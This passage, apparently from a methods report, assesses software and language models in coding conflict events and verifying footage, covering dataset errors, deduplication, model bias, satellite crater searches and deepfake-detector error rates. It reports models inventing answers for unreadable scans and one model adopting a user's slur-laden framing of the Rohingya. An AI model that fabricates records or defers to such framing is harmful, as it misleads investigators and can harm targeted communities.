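| UCDP | Researchers | 1989–2023 | 350,000 |

GDELT is over 400 times as large as ACLED, partly because it includes events such as diplomatic statements. One news event also produces several rows in GDELT, one for each pair of actors and each event code, according to *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026). An article reporting that gunmen attacked a village, the army blamed rebels and a minister promised aid could produce three rows. GDELT's great advantage is speed. Its newer version updates every 15 minutes, while ACLED updates weekly.

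Error rates for whole datasets are hard to find. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) reported that nobody had yet published an evaluation of ICEWS's accuracy. In *Growing Pains for Global Monitoring of Societal Events*, Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) checked protest records against the underlying articles. About a fifth of the GDELT records they could check described a real protest, compared with about four-fifths for ICEWS. These figures are old and don't carry over to POLECAT, which uses newer language technology.

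Machine-coded datasets also differ from one another. *Creating a Real-Time, Reproducible Event Dataset* (2016) compared two of them, ICEWS and Phoenix. The correlation between their daily totals was only 0.49, even when days with few recorded events were excluded. One of the two largest differences was in "material conflict", the category that includes physical attacks, because the designers of the coding programs had defined the categories slightly differently.

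Researchers make mistakes too, but comparisons between datasets tend to hide them. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) notes that most evaluations of machine-coded data treat human-coded data as the truth. If a program and an ACLED coder disagree about an attack, the program counts as wrong. A better test compares the data with a record made independently of the news. Weidmann did this in 2015 when he compared UCDP's events in Afghanistan with military reports.

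### One village, five reports

Suppose five outlets report violence around an invented village called Tamba.

| Outlet | Date | Place | Attackers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local radio | 3 March | Tamba | Gunmen | 9 villagers |
| News agency | 3 March | Tamba | Rebels, according to the army | 12 villagers |
| National newspaper | 4 March | Gorri district | Bandits | 14 villagers |
| State television | 4 March | Near Tamba | Soldiers | 6 "terrorists" |
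| Foreign website | 4 March | Tanba | An ethnic militia | 21 people |

A program that merges reports only when the place and date match will combine the first two and treat the others as separate. If it keeps the higher death toll for the merged pair, it records four events and 53 deaths.

An analyst sees that "Tanba" is a misspelling and that the newspaper gave its publication date. She assumes that state television is presenting the massacre as an army victory, so she merges all five reports into one event with 21 deaths. In fact, attackers killed 15 villagers during the night, and soldiers shot six men at a nearby bridge the next morning. The foreign website had added the two death tolls together. The analyst's total is right, but she has blamed the village's attackers for six deaths caused by soldiers, and nobody will now ask whether those six men were fighters.

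Loosening the program's rule to allow nearby places and dates would produce the same mistake. In *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets*, Anderson, Benítez and colleagues (2025) faced this trade-off with newspaper articles about the conflict in Colombia. They trained a program on pairs of articles that people had labelled as describing the same event or different ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, the program correctly matched 95% of the pairs about the same event but wrongly matched 28% of the pairs about different events.

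Such a high rate of false matches would merge far too many unrelated articles in a full archive, where most pairs are unrelated. The researchers therefore set a much stricter threshold, chosen so that the overall share of duplicates was close to that in their hand-labelled sample. This gives a plausible total, but the program could still be merging the wrong articles. A team can check by comparing victims' names, burial lists and times of day in a sample of merged groups and a sample of similar events left separate.

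### What language models get right

Anderson and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to answer 32 questions about each of 235,000 scanned articles in Spanish. When they checked 514 results by hand, the location was correct in 507 and the responsible group in 489. The number of victims was wrong in 53, or about one in ten, usually because an article mentioned several kinds of victim. For instance, the model reported 14 victims when an article listed 14 dead and 23 injured.

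These results come from the easier articles. The model struggled with reports of several attacks, so the researchers removed 59,380 of them, assuming that other articles covered each attack separately. That assumption is weak for attacks on remote villages, which may get only one line in a weekly round-up. They also found the model more accurate when asked whether the FARC, a guerrilla group, was involved than when asked who the attacker was. Investigators who copy this method should ask the same question about every armed group, including the army, or the data will over-represent the groups they thought to name.

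Gu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o-mini could sort 500 documents into events. GTD researchers had found 371 event sets, and the best method using the model reproduced 203 of them exactly, compared with 12 for the existing keyword-based method. This is a large improvement for an analyst who wants related articles side by side, but nearly half the events would have a missing or misplaced document if nobody checked.

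The model was more useful for filling in fields. Coders worked about 25% faster when they could see its suggestions, and they adopted about 60% of the suggestions. The share adopted ranged from 92% for country to 40% for location, where the model might give a region when the coders wanted a village. Coders also agreed more with one another when they saw the suggestions, which could mean that the suggestions helped or that everyone copied the same errors. Over-reliance was probably not extreme, because coders who couldn't see the suggestions still chose the same answer as the model more than 55% of the time.

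A written codebook helps, though a model may not follow it faithfully. He et al. gave English news texts to four small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and compared their answers with human labels. When the models were given only the names of 15 event types, their average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.457. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633, still well below the 0.824 of an older system designed for this codebook.

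The researchers then listed the same rules in reverse order, and 21.2% of the answers changed, although the order of the rules should not affect how an event is classified. A team can run this test without knowing the correct answers, and it should send the events whose labels change to a person.

### Does the label depend on who did it?

*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested models for bias in classifying violence in Nigeria and Cameroon. The study used 1,000 events from each country and treated ACLED's labels as correct. The models read ACLED's own English descriptions, so people had already found the reports and merged the duplicates.

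Four small general models correctly sorted 62% to 70% of events in Cameroon and 65% to 79% in Nigeria into six types. Two models trained on 81,104 African events from ACLED were right 94% to 97% of the time. In Cameroon, Google's Gemma 3 4B mislabelled 62 of 339 battles as violence against civilians but never made the opposite mistake, so an investigator who relied on it would report many clashes between armed groups as attacks on civilians.

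Muki and Owolabi also found that models were less likely to label an event as violence against civilians when it involved state forces, by up to 36 percentage points in Nigeria. Much of this gap, which they treat as bias, seems to come from ACLED's labels. The two specially trained models matched those labels about 97% of the time in Nigeria and still showed gaps of about 31 points. Half the events involved state forces, so their 3% error rate could account for at most 6 of those points.

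The errors are better evidence of bias. When ACLED recorded violence against civilians in Nigeria, Mistral 7B missed it 22.5 percentage points more often if state forces were involved. Llama 3.2 3B wrongly labelled events as violence against civilians 17.7 percentage points more often when non-state groups were involved. In a small sample of Cameroonian events, however, swapping the actors' names did not detectably change the labels more often than neutral edits did. The actor's name alone may therefore not explain the errors.

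Loaded wording had a clearer effect. Adding "unprovoked" to descriptions of Nigerian events changed the label in 21.1% of cases, compared with 4.4% for neutral edits. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since an unprovoked attack is less likely to be a battle. But armed groups and governments choose such words for their press releases, and a model that repeats their judgement as a category makes it look like data. (The most dramatic figure in the paper, 66.7% for "violating human rights", comes from just six cases.)

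None of this measures bias between ethnic groups. A team could test for that by swapping the groups' names in a few hundred reports and counting how often the event type or the alleged perpetrator's role changes in the model's output. Larger models may do better than the small ones in these studies, but the test is easy to repeat whenever the team changes its model.

### Invented details and missing disagreements

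A human coder who can't find a death toll writes "not available". Gu and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did this in only about a quarter of the cases where the information was missing, and otherwise supplied an answer. Anderson and colleagues found that text-recognition software had made four of their 514 scans unreadable, but GPT-4o-mini had answered the questions about them anyway. At that rate, 100,000 articles would yield nearly 800 invented records. To address this, the researchers excluded very short texts, which were usually failed scans. A more general safeguard is to require the model to quote the exact sentence behind each answer, and have a simple program check that the sentence appears in the source.

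A quoted sentence won't show that another source disagrees. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) planted two contradictory statements in collections of news articles in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. For example, two articles named different people as the editor of the same newspaper. They then asked 12 models for the name. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave one name without mentioning the other in 2,385 of 2,400 attempts when the collection had about 25,000 words, and in every attempt when it had about 1,000.

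The instructions asked for only a name, which discouraged the models from mentioning a conflict. Removing that restriction helped, but the models still missed most of the contradictions in the settings the researchers repeated. The models also used little or no step-by-step reasoning. Östling and Kurfalı cite research in which leading models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them, so a team should at least tell the model to look for contradictions.

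Language was the deciding factor in fewer than one in ten comparisons. When it was, the models tended to ignore information in Russian, and several favoured the language of the question. An analyst who asks in English about a village attack might get the English-language version of events. Earlier research cited in the paper found that models also favour repeated claims, sometimes over more credible sources. If 30 websites copy an army statement and one local reporter contradicts it, a model is likely to favour the army's account.

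A short summary can include conflicting details that a row of data would leave out. Colombia's Center for Historical Memory lists a death in San Pablo in June 2011 as a bombing by the air force. According to GPT-4o-mini's summary of an article about the same death, a 17-year-old boy allegedly died in a bombing, but his body had four gunshot wounds. Anderson and colleagues present this as an example of the richer detail in newspapers. Given the wounds, an investigator would also want to look into how he died before accepting the word "bombing".

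A human-curated collection reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. GANNET SituationHub, a system for humanitarian analysts, writes reports using only sources that people have chosen. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Mahanta and Johnson describe how Data Friendly Space, which developed the system, uses it. After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the system took in government propaganda that resembled ordinary crisis reporting. The Myanmar Information Management Unit spotted it during a manual review, and staff excluded it from the analysis. On another occasion, the system cited a UNICEF document but took the information from a similar one about Cameroon.

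GANNET also repeatedly combined Gaza and the West Bank in one summary, which obscured how much worse conditions were in Gaza. The developers reconfigured it to report on each governorate separately. They now match human review to the stakes, so analysts check outputs that affect aid more closely than background information, which is a sensible use of limited time. However, this information comes from the developers and includes no error rates, so it is unclear how many mistakes reviewers missed.

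### Ethnicity and motive

The victims' ethnicity may be the hardest field to fill in, apart from the attackers' motive. Reports often omit ethnicity, so analysts and models may guess it from names, places or languages. Different ethnic groups share names through religion and marriage. People may speak a neighbouring group's language because it is used in the market, or because speaking their own has become dangerous.

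Guessing ethnicity from location is especially risky. Suppose 80% of a district belongs to one group and 20% to another. Assuming every resident belongs to the majority would be right 80% of the time. But if a militia comes to the district to kill members of the minority, the same method would misidentify every victim's group and record the killings as an attack on the majority.

Motive is even harder to determine. If herders from one group kill farmers from another, they may be fighting over land, avenging an earlier killing, stealing cattle, trying to drive out an ethnic group, or several of these at once. An analyst can't tell which just from knowing that the two sides belong to different groups. Better evidence would be what the attackers said, whether they separated people by group before killing them, and whether leaders had incited violence.

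Existing datasets can make the division of work look simpler than it is. GDELT has a code for ethnic cleansing, and *A complex network analysis of ethnic conflicts and human rights violations* (2017) used it to measure ethnic conflict around the world. The paper reports that a very small fraction of the entries described no such event, including some about the absence of ethnic violence. A larger concern is that a politician's accusation of ethnic cleansing can receive the same code as a confirmed case. ACLED includes ethnic labels in some actors' names, such as "Fulani Ethnic Militia", but these labels describe the armed group and don't establish why it attacked.

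A model can also adopt one side's view of whether a group exists. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked for help with an aid assessment in Myanmar's Rakhine State. The user called people "kalar", a slur, and said they were now claiming to be Rohingya. xAI's Grok 4 treated Rohingya identity as "a point of contention" instead of objecting. It failed 60% of the test's scenarios involving coded language and slurs, while the best models failed none. Developers can therefore fix this fault, and a team should check for it before choosing a model.

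A wrong attribution can provoke revenge against people who had nothing to do with an attack. It can also damage a criminal case, because charges of genocide and ethnic persecution depend on whom the attackers targeted and why. Investigators therefore need sources who know the area, preferably from more than one community, since local people may also take sides. They should ask each source how they know a victim's or attacker's ethnicity, and record "the survivor identified herself as", "a neighbour said" and "the coder inferred" as separate entries. They should also accept "unknown" as an entry for ethnicity.

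That suggests a different division of labour for each part of the row:

| Task | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find reports | Search widely and rank the results | Read a sample of what it left out |
| Merge duplicates | Group similar reports | Decide which describe the same event |
| Date and place | Suggest an answer with the quoted source | Check a sample, and every row behind a published finding |
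| Deaths | List every figure and its source | Set a low, best and high estimate |
| Event type | Classify the event separately | Classify it without seeing the program's answer, then settle disagreements |
| Perpetrator | List each source's claim | Weigh the claims or record "unknown" |
| Ethnicity and motive | Find relevant passages | Decide with the help of local sources |

For Tamba, an analyst using this table would see five tolls and four descriptions of the village's attackers. She might still assume that the soldiers' victims were part of the village massacre, but a colleague could question that assumption because state television has a separate entry.

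### Attacks that nobody reports

Careful reading can correct what an article says, but neither a researcher nor a program can code an attack that never appears in their sources. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) describes how UCDP searches the news archive Factiva before people annotate the results. ACLED also uses reports from organisations and local informants, which helps where reporters are absent.

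Suppose two districts each suffer 100 attacks in a year. Journalists report 60 in the district with a city and 20 in the one without a paved road. Human and machine coders working from these reports would both find the first district three times as violent. If a radio station later opens in the second district and reporting doubles, its recorded violence will double, even if the number of attacks stays the same. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* warns that a growing volume of news can also create false events and duplicates.

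Comparing two records gives some idea of how much each one misses. Anderson and colleagues could match only 6% to 10% of their Colombian events to the Center for Historical Memory's records, and those matches made up 12% to 20% of the Center's events. The two collections cover different years and the matching was approximate, so these figures don't measure how many attacks both missed. But the small overlap suggests that a map based on either record alone would be very incomplete.

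Investigators can partly fill the gap with clinic registers, burial records and local monitors. They can also look for physical damage, which doesn't depend on a reporter reaching the place.

### Bomb craters in Gaza

In late 2023, *The New York Times* investigated whether Israel had dropped 2,000-pound bombs in the part of southern Gaza where it had told civilians to go for safety. Its reporters trained a program to find bomb craters in satellite images. According to Business Insider (2023), the program flagged about 1,600 possible craters, and the reporters checked each one by hand. They rejected shadows, water towers and craters from an earlier conflict.

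The reporters then measured the remaining craters. According to Pictures of the Year International, which named the investigation an awards finalist, munitions experts said that typically only 2,000-pound bombs leave craters about 40 feet (12 metres) or more across in light, sandy soil like Gaza's. The reporters identified 208 craters of that size in satellite imagery and drone footage from the first six weeks of the war.

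The program's precision may have been higher than 13% (208 out of 1,600), because many of the other candidates may have been real craters that were too small. It is also unclear how many large craters the program missed, though L'Indipendente's *Israele ha usato le bombe più distruttive* (2023) quotes a warning that many had probably not been captured. Missing some was acceptable for this investigation because the reporters wanted to show that Israel had used these bombs routinely in the area, and any missed craters would only have strengthened that finding. They couldn't have used the same search to show that a neighbourhood had escaped bombing.

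Qiblawi, Goodwin and colleagues reported that a separate search by CNN and the AI company Synthetaic found more than 500 craters over 12 metres wide in the first month of the war. The two totals cover different areas and periods, so they don't conflict. Together they strengthen the evidence that large bombs were used, though both depend on the same rule about crater size.

Triage worked well here because anyone with the image can remeasure a crater, while ethnicity and motive leave no such measurable trace. Even with a crater, investigators need other evidence to establish what the target was and whether anyone died. Asked about the findings, an Israeli military spokesperson said the priority was destroying Hamas and the military would examine such questions later.

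Damage to buildings is harder to judge from above, but radar can help. A building usually reflects radar in much the same way from one satellite pass to the next, so a sudden change may mean it has been damaged. *Active InSAR Monitoring of Building Damage in Gaza During the Israel-Hamas War* (Scher and Van Den Hoek, 2025) used this method to track destruction week by week, and detected 92.5% of the damage the United Nations had recorded, with a false positive rate of 1.2%.

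Those flags are more reliable where destruction is widespread. If half of a town's 10,000 buildings are damaged, the same rates would give 4,625 correct flags and 60 false ones. If only 100 are damaged, they would give about 93 correct flags and 119 false ones. The method is therefore much better suited to mapping the destruction of a city than to finding a few burned houses in a village. In the village, an analyst would need to check each flag against a sharper image, which may not be available. For example, Scientific American reported that up-to-date satellite images of Gaza became harder to obtain during the first weeks of the war.

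### What a forecast can support

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, uses records of past violence and other data to forecast deaths from armed conflict for each month up to three years ahead. If the forecasts are calibrated, violence will occur in about one in five places given a 20% risk.

A 20% risk of violence can justify preparation. Suppose moving medical supplies to a district costs $10,000 and would prevent $100,000 worth of harm if violence broke out. The move is worthwhile on average at any probability above 10%, so it makes sense at 20% even though violence probably won't break out. Planners also need to know which harms the forecast covers, because a model that predicts deaths may miss a campaign of expulsions in which few people die.

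Forecasts reproduce the faults in their data. *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net* (2022) added 100 series from GDELT to the ViEWS data. The researchers first had to remove repeated coverage of the same events, but they could not add attacks that the news had missed. A forecast of little violence in a district without reporters may partly reflect missing coverage.

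An investigator can't use a forecast as evidence that an attack happened. If ViEWS gave a district a 70% risk of deadly violence in March, that figure came from information available before March, so it can't show what happened that month. Forecasts are even less useful for deciding who was responsible. If earlier coders wrongly blamed one ethnic group for several attacks, a model trained on their records might predict more violence where that group lives. An investigator who treated the prediction as evidence against the group would be counting the coders' mistake a second time.

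## How should the work be divided in media forensics?

A detector's verdict that a video is "92% fake" is much harder to check than the measurement of a bomb crater, which anyone with the same satellite image can repeat. One reason is that "fake" can mean several things. A team should decide which meaning it is asking about before it runs a detector, because software helps a lot with some of these questions and hardly at all with others.

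### Four questions behind one score

A suspicious video may be entirely AI-generated or an edited recording. It may also be an unedited recording from another war or of an impersonator. Most detectors look only for signs of generation or editing.

| Question | Method | What software can do | What the analyst has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI generate it? | AI detection, watermark checks, provenance data | Score the file and read any embedded record | Decide whether the tool suits this kind of material |
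| Did someone edit it? | Comparison with earlier copies | Find copies and mark regions that look altered | Decide whether the edit changes the meaning |
| Does it show the claimed place and time? | Source tracing, geolocation, chronolocation | Find similar images and suggest locations | Match landmarks and shadows, and contact the person who filmed it |
| Is the speaker the person named? | Voice comparison | Measure similarity to verified recordings | Choose the recordings and judge dialect and phrasing |

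WITNESS, a video-focused human rights organisation, runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists, fact-checkers and rights groups with forensic experts. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes one of its cases, a video used as evidence in Georgian legal proceedings against protesters. A detection tool flagged the video as AI because parts were blurred and a red circle marked a key area. The experts explained that these were ordinary edits, so the flag was not evidence that AI had generated the scene. A tool that marks the suspicious region, as *Media Meets Communication in 6G* (2026) recommends, would make such mistakes easier to spot.

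Tracing the source can help when detectors disagree. Pro-Russian accounts shared an image of a Ukrainian soldier who had lost several limbs, and used it to link Ukraine's army to Nazism. Detectors gave conflicting results, according to *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025). Analysts resolved the case by tracking related accounts, looking for images in a similar style and using other kinds of image analysis.

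An AI detector can't identify a human impersonator, because a human voice contains no traces of AI. In a leaked call, a man said to be the Georgian cleric Dorote Yurashvili withdrew his support for protests. Fact-checkers asked the Force whether AI had produced the voice and whether it was his. To answer the second question, experts compare a recording with verified samples of the speaker. In a case about the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, one team also made an AI clone of his voice and compared it with the disputed recording. Comparison is much harder when the speaker is a local commander who has rarely spoken in public.

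*Provenance data* is a record, attached to a file, of how the file was made and edited. Under C2PA, an industry standard, a camera or editing program can add a digital signature, which no longer matches if anyone changes the signed content. A valid signature is good evidence of which device or program produced the file. It doesn't establish that the caption is true, and somebody could use a signing camera to film a fake on a monitor. A missing record means little, because most files never had one and platforms often remove it. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) identifies problems with implementing provenance systems as a main reason why detection tools remain necessary.

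### How a detector reaches its score

Most detectors are neural networks trained on labelled examples of real and fake media. A video detector typically picks out some frames, shrinks them to a fixed size, scores them and combines the scores. Some first crop each frame to the face. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, a paper by the detection company BitMind, describes a system that shrinks pictures to 384 by 384 pixels, about 7% of the pixels in a high-definition frame. The system's standard video mode uses about 16 frames. Spread evenly over a ten-minute video, those frames would be about 37 seconds apart, so a brief edit could fall between them.

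Many detectors rely on patterns too faint to see. To expose them, researchers can subtract a smoothed copy of a picture from the original, which leaves mostly noise. The Fourier transform then finds regular patterns in that noise, some of which come from the way a generator builds images. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this with political fakes from social media and found that their patterns differed substantially from those of the laboratory fakes that researchers use to train detectors. The genuine images also differed from laboratory ones.

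**Compression** discards the fine detail that contains these patterns. The Force received a video of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky apparently making an obscene gesture during peace talks with Ukraine, but the resolution was too low for its detectors to give a conclusive result.

**Re-recording** does more damage, because it creates a new file. In June 2025, the Force examined a clip of Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran. Somebody had made the clip by filming security camera footage on a monitor, which lost the original metadata and obscured any other digital traces, so even a confident "no AI" result could have meant only that a real camera had filmed a real screen.

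**Scenes without faces** are a problem because many developers designed their detectors for faces. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) classified 389 papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake and found that 71% dealt with face swaps or talking-head videos of public figures, as did ten of 13 widely cited test sets. Conflict investigators more often have footage of explosions, fires and night-time operations. If BitMind's detector for videos of people can't find a face, it crops the centre of the picture, whatever is there. The company has a separate detector for general video, so an analyst who picks the wrong one may get a score with little meaning.

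Audio tools fail on **unfamiliar languages and formats**. In Cambodia, a leaked clip appeared to capture a former prime minister ordering an assassination, but some tools couldn't analyse it because they didn't support Khmer. Tools also failed on a recording from Sudan, apparently of military leaders ordering attacks on civilians over walkie-talkies, because radio sound differs from the recordings in the training data. Wojciak and anlen report that experts who didn't know a language had to rely on the tools' results alone, so they couldn't spot false positives or negatives.

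In **inpainting**, someone uses AI to replace one part of a real picture, such as a sign that a child is holding. Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* that these images are generally harder to detect because only the pixels in the replaced part are AI-generated.

WITNESS used cases like these to write TRIED, a checklist for judging detectors. It covers whether a tool works on real-world material, explains its results and is accessible to the people who need it, as well as fairness, updates and how well the tool fits into other verification work. TRIED doesn't measure accuracy, so a team still needs test results.

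### Fakes that really circulated

The Political Deepfakes Incident Database contains images and videos shared on social media since 2018, mostly in the United States, including genuine items that somebody had called fake. Lin and colleagues used 232 images and 173 videos from it to test detectors from universities, a US government programme and companies, as well as general AI models.

Their main measure, which Biswas also used, is *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine item. Suppose three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two genuine videos score 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a fake and a genuine video, the fake scores higher in five, so the AUC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

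AUC measures how well a tool ranks items across all thresholds. An analyst reading a verdict also needs to know how often the tool is wrong at the threshold it uses. The study reports a false acceptance rate, which here means the share of fakes a tool accepted as real. It doesn't report how often the tools called genuine material fake, but its percentages imply the counts in this table.

| Detector | Image AUC | Fake images accepted as real | Genuine images called fake | Video AUC | Fake videos accepted as real | Genuine videos called fake |
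|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM (academic) | 75% | 32 of 173 | 8 of 15 | 70% | 5 of 132 | 23 of 28 |
| PG-FDD (academic) | 65% | 15 of 173 | 13 of 15 | 74% | 6 of 132 | 25 of 28 |
| Reality Defender (paid) | 96% | 11 of 199 | 4 of 32 | – | – | – |
| AI or Not (paid) | 95% | 24 of 200 | 1 of 32 | 59% | 24 of 141 | 19 of 32 |
| Hive (paid) | 94% | 37 of 200 | 1 of 32 | 78% | 93 of 141 | 3 of 32 |
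| GPT-5 (paid) | 97% | 36 of 200 | none | 85% | 52 of 141 | 2 of 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (paid) | 65% | 13 of 200 | 13 of 32 | 80% | 35 of 141 | 10 of 32 |

(These totals don't quite match the paper's text, which gives 18 genuine images and 27 genuine videos. The academic detectors have smaller totals, probably because they skipped files in which they found no face.)

Among academic and government detectors, SRM had the highest AUC for images and PG-FDD had the highest for videos. PG-FDD caught nearly all the fake videos, but it also flagged 25 of 28 genuine ones, so a flag from it is very weak evidence that a video is fake. It may have flagged so many genuine videos partly because the researchers scored ten frames of each video and counted the video as fake if any frame scored above 0.5. If errors were independent across frames, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of genuine frames would flag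 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, of genuine videos.

The commercial tools were much better on images. On videos, all three were right less often than a program that called every video fake, which would have been right about 82% of the time. Hive was better than the other two at scoring fake videos above real ones, but it missed two-thirds of the fakes, so its threshold was probably too high for this material. One sentence in the paper describes that two-thirds as real videos called fake, which doesn't fit Hive's accuracy. The results imply that Hive called 3 of 32 real videos fake, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 24%.

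The study also scored the general AI models on a different question from the one it asked them. The researchers asked for the probability that an item was AI-generated, but the "fake" label also covers Photoshop edits, memes and cartoons. A model that correctly judged a Photoshopped picture not to be AI-generated would have been marked wrong. The results are therefore a better guide to what happens when someone asks a tool "is this fake?" than to how well the tool detects AI-generated media.

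An earlier test set, Deepfake-Eval-2024, contains deepfakes that circulated online in 2024. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, the AUC of leading open-source detectors was 45% to 50% lower on it than on academic tests, and no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy. The best commercial AUC for video was 79%. BitMind reports an AUC of 82% for its own detector in 2026, but the detector caught only 24% of the fakes when its threshold was set to flag 1% of genuine videos. A detector can be fairly good at ranking fakes above genuine videos and still miss most fakes when an investigator needs to avoid false accusations.

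Videos and images from newer generators are harder to detect. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), three general video classifiers had average AUCs of only 52% to 57% on videos from commercial generators and similar systems, and all three did worse than guessing on videos from OpenAI's Sora. Regular updates can help. BitMind found that the AUC of successive versions of its video detector rose from 86% to 94% on material from generators that were new to its oldest version. The company was testing its own product, but the result is still a good reason to record a tool's version and retest it after an update. *AIGI-26* (2026) provides a test set with images from 12 generators released in 2026, because results on earlier test sets are a poor guide to how well detectors work on the newest generators.

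### What people can see and hear

People aren't reliable deepfake detectors either. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) cites a large experiment by Groh and colleagues (2022) in which people who knew they were looking for deepfakes were right 66% of the time, and a leading model 65%. When people saw the model's estimate and could revise their answers, their accuracy rose to 73%. In *Diverse Misinformation*'s own study, viewers who hadn't been told to look for deepfakes were right only 51% of the time.

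Advice from software can improve people's accuracy because people and software make different mistakes. *Deepfake detection* (2020) found that algorithms struggled with some deepfakes that people found very easy to spot. But Groh and colleagues also found that misleading model outputs could push people towards the wrong answer, and an average can hide this. If correct advice raises people's accuracy from 66% to 85%, wrong advice lowers it to 51%, and the model is right 65% of the time, overall accuracy still rises from 66% to 73%. In an investigation, the harm would be concentrated in the kinds of footage that the model handles badly.

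Taking a majority vote among viewers mainly protects genuine videos from being called manipulated, since it can't catch manipulations that most viewers miss. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) asked online workers to judge 96 videos from two collections, with ten people judging each video. Individuals called genuine videos manipulated 22.5% of the time. The majority made that mistake with only one of the 12 genuine videos in each collection, but it missed 26 of 36 manipulated videos in one collection and 16 of 36 in the other.

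The workers were also poor at explaining what was wrong. In one collection, when they noticed a problem in a video with manipulated sound, they blamed only the picture 72% of the time. They were better at marking when the problem occurred, at least in that collection, where most of their timestamps for a typical video were close together. An analyst could use these timestamps to choose which seconds to send to a specialist, without relying on the workers' explanations.

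People's confidence in judging whether a video is real is a poor guide to their accuracy. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, showed short videos of public figures to 195 adults aged 21 to 40. The participants correctly identified about 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes, but rated their confidence at about 3.6 out of 5 for both. Those who relied on production quality did particularly badly and tended to be overconfident. Production quality could be especially misleading in a war, where genuine footage is often shaky and blurred.

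Practice may help a little. Soprano and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which brief training or feedback produced only modest gains. In an audio game described in *Recent Advancements In The Field Of Deepfake Detection* (2023), people were right about 67% of the time, rising to 80% among those who played more than ten rounds, though better players may also play for longer. Good voice clones remain hard to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook a clone for the real speaker 80% of the time.

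An analyst's main advantage is therefore access to evidence outside the file, which the journalists in the role-play study also looked for first. Raza notes that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed almost all the known deepfakes in the 2024 elections, while detection systems played little part. A linguist studied the speech rhythms and grammar in a recording of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales and helped the Force confirm that it was authentic.

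Sometimes footage is so graphic that nobody should have to watch it. A human rights group sent the Force a video so graphic that some experts chose not to view it and relied entirely on detectors. Several tools gave consistent results, which Wojciak and anlen call fortunate. But agreement is weaker evidence if the tools share training data, and the experts who hadn't watched the video couldn't tell whether an overlay had triggered the detectors. A team can reduce the distress by giving one analyst only the skyline for geolocation and another only the sound. If nobody has watched the whole video, the team should state that in its report.

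### Asking a chatbot

General AI models did surprisingly well in the test by Lin and colleagues, where GPT-5 had the highest AUC of any tool on both images and videos. GPT-5 rarely called genuine material fake, but it accepted 18% of fake images and 37% of fake videos as real. The four models that Tan and colleagues tested also tended to answer "real". A chatbot's "fake" verdict therefore deserves more attention than its "real" verdict, though Gemini 2.5 Pro called 13 of 32 genuine images fake.

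Some of the paid models may also have found published fact-checks instead of analysing the pixels. Lin and colleagues suggest that some could look up information online, and fact-checkers or other experts had already examined the material in the database. The models won't have that help with a video posted an hour ago. Accuracy alone can also make a model look better than it is. LLaVA-v1.5-13B, a free model, was right about 86% of the images and 82% of the videos because it called everything fake.

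Chatbots can get the place or event wrong too. During the Los Angeles protests over immigration raids in June 2025, chatbots attached false captions to old clips that people were resharing, according to anlen. These clips weren't AI-generated, so even a perfect AI detector wouldn't have caught the mistake. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues tested whether chatbots could tell where a picture was taken.

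An analyst should therefore treat a location suggested by a chatbot as a candidate match and compare it with satellite images. She should also check whether the team may upload the file, since the file could identify a witness.

### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

Falsely calling a real video fake can do as much harm as accepting a forgery. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake, but the Force's experts confirmed that it was authentic. The video showed a large crowd and a sign language interpreter from several camera angles, which the experts considered almost impossible to fake in 2025.

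This argument will weaken as video generators improve. Videos of the same event that unconnected people filmed and posted separately are better evidence than one video with several angles, because a forger would have to produce matching versions and get them onto unrelated accounts. Even so, anlen and Wojciak point out in *TRIED* that it is inherently harder to prove that nobody manipulated a file than to find a manipulation. For example, one altered hand may expose a fake, but analysts can't conclude that a video is real just because a hand looks normal.

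Wojciak and anlen also write that false claims of AI are growing even faster than AI manipulation, but they give no counts to show how much faster. The benchmark results show that careless use of detectors could add to these false claims. If a team ran PG-FDD on 100 genuine videos like those in the test, the detector would wrongly label about 89 of them fake.

Teams should therefore hold the claim that a video is AI-generated to the same standard as the claim that it shows a war crime. An analyst making either claim needs to explain the evidence for it, and a detector score alone usually isn't enough.

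### Checking one suspect video

Suppose a 40-second clip appears on Telegram with the caption "Air force bombs Darsa market, 14 May". A voice on a radio orders the strike, and the caption attributes the order to a named commander. The town and the case are invented.

1. **Save the post and separate the claims.** The analyst preserves the file and its hash value. She writes down four questions: whether a camera recorded the scene, whether anyone edited it, whether it shows Darsa on 14 May, and whether the voice is the commander's.
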